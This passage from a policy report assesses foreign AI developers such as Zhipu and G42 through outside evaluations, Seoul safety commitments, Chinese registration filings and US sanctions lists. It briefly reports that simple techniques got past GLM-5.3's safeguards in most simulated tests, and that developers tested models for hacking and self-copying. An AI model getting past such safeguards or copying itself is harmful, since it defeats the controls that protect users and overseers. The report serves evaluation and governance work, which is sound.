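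CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as propaganda because it found V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. Lutnick's remarks are evidence about the department's aims, but they do not change the scores. Bias is more likely to affect which tests an evaluator runs and which results it headlines.

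The usual reply to the critics is that anyone can download the weights and repeat the test. Several organisations have tested the same models, though mostly with different tasks. AISI's agreement with CAISI on GLM-5.2 is useful, but the two institutes work together, so their findings may not be fully independent. Axios reports that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models in tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, a better result than CAISI's. Both results could be right, because the companies tested how well models investigate attacks and find flaws, whereas CAISI's main cyber tests involved exploiting flaws and solving security puzzles.

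GLM-5.3 has had even more outside testers. Irregular tested the released weights, and Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found the model more than twice as capable of developing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Anthropic also tested it, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never worked against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so someone who sells neither product needs to repeat this comparison. The paper also cites CAISI's September finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

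No one appears to have published an exact repeat of CAISI's full set of tests, and published weights alone would not make one possible. CAISI keeps its programming test private, which makes sense because, as Max Fenkell of the data company Scale AI told FedScoop, models learn to do well on tests that circulate widely. An outsider also cannot get the American reference models with their filters off. The hardware is expensive too. At 8 bits per number, a model the size of GLM-5 takes up 744 gigabytes, so the weights alone need six of Nvidia's 141-gigabyte H200 chips.

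A sceptical laboratory could still repeat part of the work. CAISI's 285 security puzzles are public, and CAISI has published GLM-5.2's score of about 39 percent, along with the budget and main settings. If a university in Singapore or São Paulo got a similar score, it would be difficult to argue that CAISI had understated the Chinese model's score. The university could then choose additional tests, including some on which it expected the American models to do badly.

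## Checking safety commitments and filings made at home

A university in Singapore can repeat a hacking test on GLM-5.2, but the test won't show how Zhipu's managers decided to release the model. In 2024 Zhipu and two developers in Abu Dhabi promised to explain publicly how they make such decisions. China's internet regulator also requires developers to submit test results before they open a chatbot to the Chinese public. An assessor can use both kinds of evidence, but must first find out how much of it is available abroad.

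### What the signatories promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. Companies that signed agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models before release and, where appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, to explain how they would stay below them, and, in the extreme case, not to develop or release a model. They were to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025.

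Zhipu, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute signed the commitments. The UK government, which announced them with South Korea, called it a world first to have American, Chinese and Middle Eastern companies on one list. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Sber and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence did not sign, and Humain did not exist yet. Four more companies later joined the original 16, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models. Two of them, MiniMax and 01.AI, are Chinese start-ups.

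The text gives signatories a good deal of discretion. It covers only "frontier" models, those that match or exceed the most advanced. A company may change its approach if it publicly explains why. It may also keep sensitive details from the public, although it should share them with trusted actors such as its home government. Zhipu's home government is China's, and G42's is that of the United Arab Emirates, whose national security adviser chairs the company. A government that has invested in a developer could therefore learn much more than foreign readers do, without the developer breaking its promise.

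### Who has published a framework

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), which first circulated in November 2025, found that all three Chinese signatories and five of the other 17 had not published the promised framework. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, helps to explain the total of eight. Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Mistral and Inflection had published nothing of the kind. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counts neither.

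Zhipu had still not published a framework by 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of leading developers by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, stopped collecting evidence on that date. Zhipu told the institute that it has an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, but has not published it because the field is changing fast and many uncertainties remain. This is a weak reason, since the commitments allowed for approaches to change and included publishing updates when they did.

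Zhipu has a better argument, which is that its models are not "frontier" because they do not match the most advanced. The Technology Innovation Institute could say the same of its Falcon models with even more reason. But both signed a document that set a publication date, and G42 met that date although its Jais models are not at the frontier either.

Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) reported that G42 published its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. A summary on G42's website describes thresholds for two dangers, help with biological weapons and automated cyberattacks, and mentions autonomous operation and manipulation as possible additions. When a model reaches a threshold, G42 is supposed to move to a higher level of safeguards. There are four levels for how it offers the model and four for how it protects the weights.

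The Technology Innovation Institute attaches an acceptable-use policy to its Falcon licences. The policy restricts what users may do with a model, but it does not make up for the lack of a safety framework, which would have to set out what the institute itself does before releasing a model.

A published framework can still be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practices of all the others would score only 54 percent, three times the median. The study also found that vague wording made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. G42's summary has this problem in places. For example, its highest deployment level consists of "maximum safety protocols", which is not specific enough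 on its own for an inspector to fail a company.

### Turning the promises into checks

To check a general promise, an assessor has to break it into yes-or-no questions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They divided the promises into 30 questions, each in the words of the original text, and looked for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The companies scored 53 percent on average overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

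A zero in that study means the researchers found no public evidence, not that a company broke a promise. An assessor of the Seoul commitments must make the same distinction. If a company promised to publish a document by a certain date and did not, it has broken the promise. If it promised to guard its unreleased weights and has published nothing about them, the assessor should write "unknown".

The table applies this to Zhipu and G42. The Roman numerals are those of the commitments.

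| Promise | Evidence that would show it kept | Who can see the evidence | Zhipu | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | The document and its date | The public | None by June 2026 | Published on 6 February 2025 |
| Assess risks before release (I) | Dated test results for each model | Inspectors, unless the developer publishes them; outside testers can repeat some tests | Little that outsiders can assess | Promises evaluations throughout a model's life |
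| Set thresholds for intolerable risk (II) | Defined abilities or scores, with examples | The public | None published | Thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Apply safeguards (III) | Tests of refusals and filters; security controls on unreleased weights | Outside testers for refusals; inspectors for security | Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in outside tests | Four levels each for deployment and security |
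| Stop if the risk stays too high (IV) | A written rule, and records of its use | The public for the rule; inspectors for the records | No published rule | Stricter safeguards at each threshold |
| Keep improving its methods (V) | Revised frameworks; staff and budgets | The public for revisions; inspectors for the rest | Some safety research in its products | A three-phase plan |
| Assign responsibility (VI) | Named officers; minutes of meetings | The public for names, if published; inspectors for minutes | Says it has an incident commander; no clear governance structure | A Frontier AI Governance Board |
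| Report publicly on all this (VII) | Regular reports with results | The public | Answered the institute's survey | Promised annual transparency reports |
| Explain the role of outsiders (VIII) | Names of outside testers and what they could see | The public | No framework that explains it | Worked with METR and the non-profit SaferAI on the framework |

G42's annual reports are the easiest item to follow up. The first should have appeared by about February 2026, a year after the framework. G42's summary page offers the framework for download but not the report, so an assessor should ask G42 for it. To add much to the framework, the report would need to give test results for particular Jais models rather than only describe procedures.

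Zhipu may have done more than its missing framework suggests. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had tested rolling back a model worldwide within 12 hours and had held a live emergency drill in the past year. It also claimed to have staff on duty around the clock and 24-hour contacts in government agencies. No outsider appears to have confirmed any of this, but an inspector could check the drill quite quickly by asking for its date, that day's system logs and the list of faults found.

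Zhipu's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights may have been the kind of caution called for in commitment IV. But because Zhipu has published no threshold, outsiders can't tell whether a test result caused the delay or the engineers needed more time.

Companies can also loosen a framework after publishing it. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. Under the Seoul text, companies may make such changes if they explain them. An assessor should keep a dated copy of each version of G42's framework, because a later version could remove the promise they are checking without notice.

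### China's own industry commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, drawn up by the state-backed AI Industry Alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu among the first signatories. DeepSeek also signed, so these commitments cover two important developers that the Seoul commitments do not.

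The companies promised to test models before release, keep testing them afterwards, fix security weaknesses promptly, protect training data against tampering, and study the risks of new applications such as AI agents. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the wording strongly similar to the Seoul text, as both call for deliberate attempts to make models misbehave, openness about what models can and cannot do, and internal teams responsible for security.

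The Chinese text calls for companies to define "realistic safety risk baselines", which sounds similar to the Seoul thresholds, but it sets no date for publishing a framework and does not commit them to withhold a model whose risks stay too high. An assessor can use this text to hold Alibaba to pre-release testing, but not to a published threshold.

The signatories updated their commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where five more companies joined. In the new version, they commit to assessing more closely how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues read this as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse.

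Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published risk evaluations. They also cite a report that DeepSeek tested its models for the ability to hack and to copy themselves, but did not release the results. If that report is right, DeepSeek has kept the promise to test, but only DeepSeek and perhaps Chinese officials know what it found.

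### What the safety ratings measure

Someone without time to check each commitment may turn to a published rating, such as the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index of nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests for dangerous abilities or protects whistleblowers, and sent it to seven outside experts. The experts graded each company in up to six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing, and could decide which indicators mattered most. The overall score is the average of the six area grades on the US university scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is zero.

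Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only what companies disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures, on topics such as training data, computing and how people use the model. A company gets a point for publishing its energy consumption, however high the figure is. When a company did not submit its own report, as with DeepSeek, the Stanford researchers compiled one from public documents.

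| Developer | Future of Life Institute, overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Stanford, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | 46 |
| Zhipu | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | Not scored |
| Alibaba | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | 26 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | 14 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | 32 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | 18 |

Neither index rates G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Humain or Sber. The gap of 0.01 between Zhipu and Alibaba is too small to mean anything with seven graders. DeepSeek fails the safety index but scores 32 for transparency, close to OpenAI's 35 and just above Meta's 31, probably because it publishes detailed technical papers. Those papers explain how DeepSeek trained its models but contain little about how it would handle a dangerous one.

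Chinese developers can object that such ratings reward companies for publishing in English. A Chinese company may publish nothing but send a regulator, in Chinese, much the same information that a Californian company posts online as a policy. The institute partly accepts this objection, and gives its graders a summary of the Chinese rules in each area so that they do not mistake a different legal system for carelessness. One of the seven graders, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing.

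The objection is stronger if it is about joining Western initiatives. Five of the ten indicators for information sharing cover whether a company has taken part in something that began outside China, such as the EU's code of practice or the G7's reporting scheme. The institute notes in its table that Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not based in a G7 country. Another of the five indicators is whether the company answered the institute's survey, and of these three only Zhipu did.

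But language does not explain the low grades very well. Mistral and xAI publish in English and scored below both Zhipu and Alibaba. According to the index, the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory environment, so the summaries of Chinese law seem to have helped them. Zhipu's framework is also missing in Chinese. An assessor who suspects a language bias can test for it by searching in Chinese for the information behind a company's low-scoring indicators and counting how many answers change.

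A more serious weakness, which applies to companies in every country, is that the institute cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are true. A company could get as much credit for describing a drill it never held as for holding one.

### What developers file in China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, a category that in practice includes any popular chatbot. A provider normally applies through the regulator's office in its province. The application contains the provider's own safety assessment, terms of service, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and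 test questions. Officials can also put questions to the model themselves.

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should cover. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to show that its service was ready. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, unfair commercial practices, harm to individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medical advice. It also sets numerical pass marks, as did the technical document that regulators used before it.

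| What the provider checks | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

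A provider must also reject a source of training data if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. The test in the last row of the table is meant to catch models that pass the other tests by refusing nearly everything. Its questions cover subjects such as Chinese history, culture and geography, which a cautious provider might otherwise block entirely.

The 90 percent mark applies to the whole sample of answers rather than to each risk. If a provider spread 1,000 questions evenly over the 31 risks, each risk would get about 32. A model could give unacceptable answers to every question on three risks, about 97 in all, and still pass. A foreign reader who wants to know about one risk would need the results for that risk, which the regulator does not publish.

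None of the 31 categories measures whether a model can break into a computer network or help someone make a pathogen. The test could include a question about building a bomb, but a model would pass by refusing to answer, whether or not it knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, and argue that regulators should add tests for catastrophic risks.

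The regulator publishes a list of registered services, which had 346 entries by the end of March 2025. Each entry gives the service's name, the company, the province, a number and a date. Anyone abroad can read the list and the standard, but not the safety assessment, the keywords, the test answers or any comments from officials. If the EU's AI Office asked Zhipu for these, Zhipu would probably need official approval to hand them over.

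The list also does not reliably show which model the regulator examined. Zhipu's chatbot was in the first group of services approved, in August 2023, and the company has replaced the model behind it many times since. The entry shows that Zhipu went through the process once, but not that anyone has tested GLM-5.4. The Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public, so a version for foreign customers, or one that only Zhipu's engineers use, may never appear in a filing.

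After launch, a provider must remove illegal content, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute notes that this reporting system was not designed for catastrophic incidents. If GLM helped someone attack a foreign hospital's network, Zhipu might well have to tell Chinese officials, but the hospital's own government would have no right to see the report.

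### China's newer risk frameworks

Chinese officials have begun to write about more extreme dangers, though mostly in non-binding documents. In September 2025, a national standards committee and China's computer emergency team issued the second version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons of mass destruction and AI that escapes human control. The framework recommends grading risks by how people use a model, how many people use it and how capable it is.

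The same committee published a guide to generative AI emergencies that month. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and advises companies to monitor their models' inputs and outputs in real time. In October 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law to mention monitoring and assessing AI risks. The law is binding, but the new language is general, and regulators have to turn it into specific duties.

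The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025 is closest to what the Seoul signatories promised. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-supported research institute, and Concordia AI wrote it for developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines", where a developer should add protection and oversight, and "red lines", where the developer may have to stop developing or releasing the model. One red line concerns models that make harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework names two public tests of biological knowledge that a developer can use to see how close its model is to that line.

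Zhipu could keep much of its Seoul promise by adopting this framework, setting its own thresholds and publishing the result. It would not need to borrow an American document. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to make such policies compulsory. They point out that Chinese emergency law already requires prevention and early warning for disasters, and that thresholds and regular tests would fit into both stages.

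Chinese institutes can already test for some of these dangers. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, reported on 15 code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. It rated two high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code from a model. This is much closer to what the British and American testers do than anything in the registration standard.

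### Home rules in the Gulf and Russia

An assessor will find much less to ask for in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh or Moscow. The United Arab Emirates has relied mainly on data protection law and voluntary principles for AI, and has no registration system like China's. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority publishes ethics principles and invites organisations to assess themselves against them. The same authority first developed ALLaM, now Humain's model, so a favourable assessment of ALLaM would come from its original developer.

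Russia has a voluntary code of AI ethics, which Sber helped to launch in 2021, and special legal regimes that relax ordinary rules for approved experiments. Neither produces a file on Sber's GigaChat model comparable to the Chinese safety assessment. The framework G42 published for the Seoul commitments is likely to be more informative than anything it must file at home in the United Arab Emirates.

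### Could a foreign regulator rely on a home filing?

A Chinese file contains some evidence that no outside tester can get, such as a check of 4,000 items of training data by people who had access to the data. If a European regulator could see that work, ignoring it would be wasteful, but the regulator would have to make sure that each piece of evidence describes the model sold in Europe.

| Item in the Chinese file | What it could support | What would have to match |
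|---|---|---|
| Registration entry | The company passed a Chinese review | The legal entity, the service and the date |
| Training data checks | The company screened its data | The data behind the exported model; the meaning of "acceptable" |
| Answers to test questions | How the model handles harmful requests | The version, the filters and the language |
| Refusal tests | The safeguards work on ordinary requests | The same, with political questions counted separately |
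| Incident reports | Known failures since launch | The model involved, and a complete set of reports |

Filters are likely to cause the most trouble. The Chinese registration covers a service, which may block a request with a keyword list before it reaches the model. A German company that downloads GLM-5 and runs it on its own computers gets none of that protection, so the Chinese results could be misleading for that company even if every number in the file is accurate.

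A regulator that obtained the answers could check them by repeating a sample. Suppose the file reports that 97 percent of 1,000 answers were acceptable, and the regulator puts 300 similar questions to the European version. A result of 96 percent would be unremarkable, but 90 percent would be very hard to explain by chance. The regulator should then ask whether the European version has different filters or the Chinese graders were more lenient.

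Some of the Chinese results would count against the model in Europe, because the standard treats certain political answers as unacceptable and a model can improve its score by refusing to discuss those topics. A European authority could leave out the political questions and recalculate the score, but only if it had the individual answers and not just the totals.

There is also a conflict of interest. Zhang and colleagues cite a legal study which argues that the Chinese government's roles as policymaker, investor, supplier, customer and regulator conflict with one another. The provider also writes most of the file. A Chinese official could fairly answer that American developers publish their own safety reports too, usually with no official check before release, and that by this standard a review by any regulator is an improvement. This is a good reason to treat Chinese and American self-assessments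 with similar caution, but a test for harmful content still doesn't measure hacking ability.

Governments rely on each other's inspections in other fields. Under an agreement that took effect in 2017, the EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories. American officials first assessed whether the inspectors in every EU country were competent and independent, which took until July 2019. Both sides were applying broadly similar manufacturing rules. China and the EU have no comparable arrangement for AI models, and one would be difficult to negotiate while their tests measure such different things.

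For now, a foreign regulator could reasonably accept a Chinese filing as proof of narrow facts, for example that a provider screened its training data or has a system for handling complaints. It should not accept one as proof that a model poses no severe risk, because the assessment does not test for that. Zhipu could make its safety tests more useful abroad without waiting for an agreement. It could run them on its published weights, with the filters off and in English as well as Chinese, and release the questions and answers alongside the model.

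## What a sanctions listing legally does

The US government added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025 without needing the company's consent. The listing makes it very hard to sell American technology to Zhipu, but it does not require Zhipu to publish its safety tests or let anyone check them. Other lists have different effects, so a developer that newspapers call "blacklisted" may be unable to buy chips or hold a dollar account, or it may only be barred from selling to the Pentagon.

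### Six lists compared

The Commerce Department's Entity List is one of several US lists. The Defense Department publishes a list of "Chinese military companies" under section 1260H of a 2021 defence law. The Treasury has one list that bars Americans from investing in certain Chinese companies and another, the SDN list, that freezes assets. The EU and Britain also freeze the assets of companies they name.

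| List | Who decides | On what ground | AI developers on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee of US departments, chaired by Commerce | The company acts, or may come to act, against US security or foreign policy interests | Zhipu, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, SenseTime, Huawei; Alibaba's subsidiary Apex |
| Section 1260H list | The Defense Department | Ties to China's military or certain state bodies, or help to its defence industry | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime, Huawei |
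| Investment-ban list | The Treasury, consulting other departments | Work in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors | SenseTime, Huawei |
| SDN list | The Treasury, sometimes with the State Department | Depends on the sanctions programme | Sber |
| EU asset freeze | The member states, unanimously | Depends on the sanctions programme | Sber |
| UK asset freeze | A government minister | Reasonable grounds to suspect involvement in conduct that the programme targets | Sber |

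DeepSeek is on none of these lists, and the three Gulf developers (G42, Humain and the Technology Innovation Institute) do not appear to be either. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security added the Beijing Academy to its Entity List in March 2025, in a batch of 80. According to the bureau's press release, *Commerce Further Restricts China’s Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025), 12 of the 80 were developing advanced AI, supercomputers or AI chips for Chinese customers close to the military. The United States, Britain and the EU all froze Sber's assets in 2022, a year before the bank launched GigaChat, so those decisions were not judgements on the model. Governments can lift sanctions at short notice, so an assessor should look up the developer's exact legal name on each official list and record the date.

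The stated grounds for a listing can be very thin. The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), published in June, covers Alibaba in two sentences, describing it as indirectly affiliated with SASAC, the state shareholding commission, and as a contributor to China's defence industry because of its affiliation with the industry ministry. The only explanation for Tencent is that it is "indirectly affiliated with the PLA", the Chinese military. The notice counts CloudWalk, a facial recognition company, as a defence contributor because the Chinese government named it a "Little Giant", a label for promising specialised firms. The department may have better evidence in classified files, but the notice does not specify what any of these companies did for the military.

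Zhipu and DeepSeek are not on the Pentagon's list, but this does not show that they lack military ties. The law covers only companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States, and the notice gives no reasons for omitting a company.

The lists also bind different people.

| List | Who must obey | What they may not do | How a company gets off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone handling items covered by US export rules, in any country | Send those items to the company without a licence | Apply to the committee, which must agree unanimously |
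| Section 1260H list | The Defense Department and its suppliers | Buy from the company; from 2027, supply the department with its products | Send evidence to the department, or sue |
| Investment-ban list | US citizens, residents and companies | Buy or sell the company's publicly traded securities | Apply to the Treasury, or sue |
| SDN list | US persons anywhere, and anyone acting in the United States | Almost any dealing, including services | Apply to the Treasury, or sue |
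| EU asset freeze | EU citizens and companies, and anyone doing business in the EU | Handle the company's assets, or provide it with money or other resources | Apply to the EU Council, or go to the EU's General Court |
| UK asset freeze | Anyone in the UK, and UK citizens and companies abroad | The same | Apply to the minister, then go to the High Court |

The Pentagon's list had almost no legal effect at first. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) describes its original effect as mainly reputational and explains that Congress later added restrictions, including a ban on Pentagon contracts for firms that share lobbyists with a listed company. A Pentagon listing can also lead to a stricter listing under the investment ban. Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology Automotive and Biotechnology Firms* (2026) notes that the president must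 now report to Congress every two years on whether companies on the Pentagon's list qualify for that ban.

Alibaba sued in June 2026, denying any military ties. On 26 October a federal judge barred the government from refusing contracts to firms because they share lobbyists with Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba stays on the Pentagon's blacklist while the main case continues. The drone maker DJI has been in court longer. In August an appeals court found that a lower court was wrong to rely only on unclassified evidence about DJI and told it to reconsider, as AsiaOne's *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* (2026) reports. A company in DJI's position may therefore have to rebut evidence it cannot see.

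### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The process has six steps, the last of which is optional.

1. A department proposes the company to the End-User Review Committee. Commerce chairs the committee, and State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury also vote.
2. The committee considers whether it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.
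3. A majority vote is enough to add the company.
4. The Commerce Department publishes a rule naming the company, the items that now need a licence, and the policy for judging licence applications.
5. Exporters must apply for a licence before sending the company any of those items.
6. The company can apply for removal or a change to its entry, which requires a unanimous vote.

When five departments vote, three can put a company on the list and any one of them can keep it there.

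The rule that listed Zhipu appeared in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, on 16 January 2025 and took effect the same day. Its one-sentence justification is that Zhipu and nine related companies advance China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The law let the Commerce Department act without warning Zhipu or inviting public comment. Goods already on their way to a port could still leave under the old rules until mid-February.

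Zhipu's suppliers need a licence for "all items subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. These cover American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology. Many of these items would normally need no licence for a Chinese buyer. Officials review applications to supply Zhipu under a presumption of denial, which means they refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Some other entries allow case-by-case review, so an assessor should read the entry before describing a listing as a ban.

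A committee vote alone does not put a company on the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in June, in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, that the committee had approved DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies for the list in 2025, but the administration had held off publishing the additions to avoid friction with Beijing. Until the Commerce Department publishes a rule adding DeepSeek, exporters have no Entity List duty towards it, though the general controls on selling advanced chips to China still apply.

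China's foreign ministry responded that the United States overstretches the idea of national security to suppress Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The delay partly supports this objection, since a company does not become less of a security risk because trade talks are going well. An American official could correctly answer that the legal test has always included foreign policy. Outsiders therefore should not treat a listing, or the lack of one, as a pure assessment of risk.

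A listing does not require proof of an offence. On 23 November 2026 the department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and six other companies in South-East Asia. It cited a significant risk that they would divert advanced chips, but Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* notes that the rule did not detail any specific violation by Apex. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips, according to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*. The department and Alibaba could both be right, because the test covers what a company might do as well as what it has done.

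Alibaba promised to use "all legal avenues" for Apex, but fewer are available than in its case against the Pentagon. Congress exempted export control decisions from the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning in court, so Apex would probably have to rely on constitutional arguments.

### What the law asks of the listed company

Zhipu's entry gives its names and addresses, the licence requirement, the licence policy and a reference to the published rule. It sets no reporting deadline, names no inspector and does not mention model safety. Zhipu can still break American law, for example by helping a supplier smuggle chips to it. But if it buys nothing covered by the rules, it can comply without sending the US government any documents.

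The other American lists work in much the same way. The Pentagon's notice includes instructions for requesting reconsideration, but a company that doesn't request it has nothing to file. Under the SDN list, people in the United States who hold a listed company's property must report it to the Treasury, so the duty falls on a bank that holds Sber's money rather than on Sber itself.

The EU and Britain each require companies listed under their Russia sanctions to report the assets they hold in that jurisdiction. The EU also requires them to cooperate with checks of those reports. Sber's listing therefore obliges it to disclose bank balances and property, but not how it trained GigaChat.

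### Asking for evidence in exchange for removal

A company that wants to leave a list has a reason to answer questions, so officials could use the removal procedure to obtain evidence that they cannot demand. The Pentagon asks for a detailed explanation "with supporting evidence" and accepts arguments that the original basis for the listing was insufficient or that circumstances have changed. The Entity List procedure also starts with information from the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) estimates that a removal request takes 15 hours to prepare, which is enough time for a letter with attachments but far too little for an independent audit.

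The evidence has to address the reason for the listing. Zhipu would need to show that it does not help China's military, perhaps by letting an outside firm check its customer contracts, research partners and sales through resellers. A strong safety framework would not answer the accusation, because a military laboratory could write one too. A test showing that GLM refuses to help hackers would not answer it either.

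The committee can also consider other factors. The same rule that added Zhipu to the list removed three Indian nuclear organisations. Its explanation for the removals cites information received through the removal procedure but is mostly about energy cooperation and the American partnership with India. If the committee can remove a nuclear research centre partly to improve relations with India, it could probably also give weight to an AI developer's offer to admit auditors.

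The Chinese telecoms company ZTE made a similar bargain under a different export ban in 2018, when it accepted a compliance team chosen by the Commerce Department so that it could buy American parts again. A smaller exchange might be easier to arrange for Zhipu. The committee could keep the company on the list but replace the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, and officials could attach reporting conditions to each licence. This change would also require a unanimous vote, but if Zhipu stopped reporting, the department could refuse the next licence instead of having to list the company again, as it would after a full removal.

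Critics could reasonably object that trading export restrictions for safety evidence would mix two separate questions. It might encourage officials to list companies to gain bargaining power, which is close to what Beijing already accuses them of doing. Zhipu might also need Chinese approval before giving records to the Commerce Department. The procedure therefore seems useful for getting evidence about military customers and chip locations, which the committee has to judge anyway. Officials who want to know about a model's dangerous abilities would do better to ask about them separately.

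### The Affiliates Rule

The Entity List has traditionally covered a named company and its branches, but not its legally separate subsidiaries, so the Commerce Department had to name Zhipu's related companies one by one. If Zhipu had set up a new company in Singapore the day after it was listed, exporters could have sold to that company without an Entity List licence, provided they had no reason to think the goods would end up with Zhipu.

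The department tried to close this gap on 29 September 2025 with the Affiliates Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, counting ownership as the Treasury does. Zhipu's hypothetical Singapore company would be covered as soon as it was formed.

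The rule extends a parent's listing to its subsidiaries but not a subsidiary's listing to its parent, so listing Apex would not put Alibaba itself on the Entity List. The rule does not apply to companies in the United States or to owners that are only on the Unverified List, and the committee can exempt particular affiliates on request.

The BIS rule also goes further than the Treasury's version by applying the strictest set of restrictions to the whole company when its owners come from different lists. *BIS Significantly Expands Application of Export Control Restricted Party Lists* (Kaniecki, Chang and Johnson, 2025) gives the example of a company that is 45 percent owned by a party on a separate military end-user list and 10 percent by a party on the Entity List. The total passes 50 percent, so the broader Entity List restrictions apply even though they come from the smaller owner.

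Exporters are liable under the rule even if they did not know who owned the buyer. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a company but not how much, it must find out, rely on a licence exception or apply for a licence. A private developer that keeps its shareholders secret could therefore lose American suppliers even if no one proves that listed parties' ownership reaches the threshold. Supporters would call this a useful incentive to disclose ownership, but the developer only has to satisfy its suppliers and may disclose nothing to the public.

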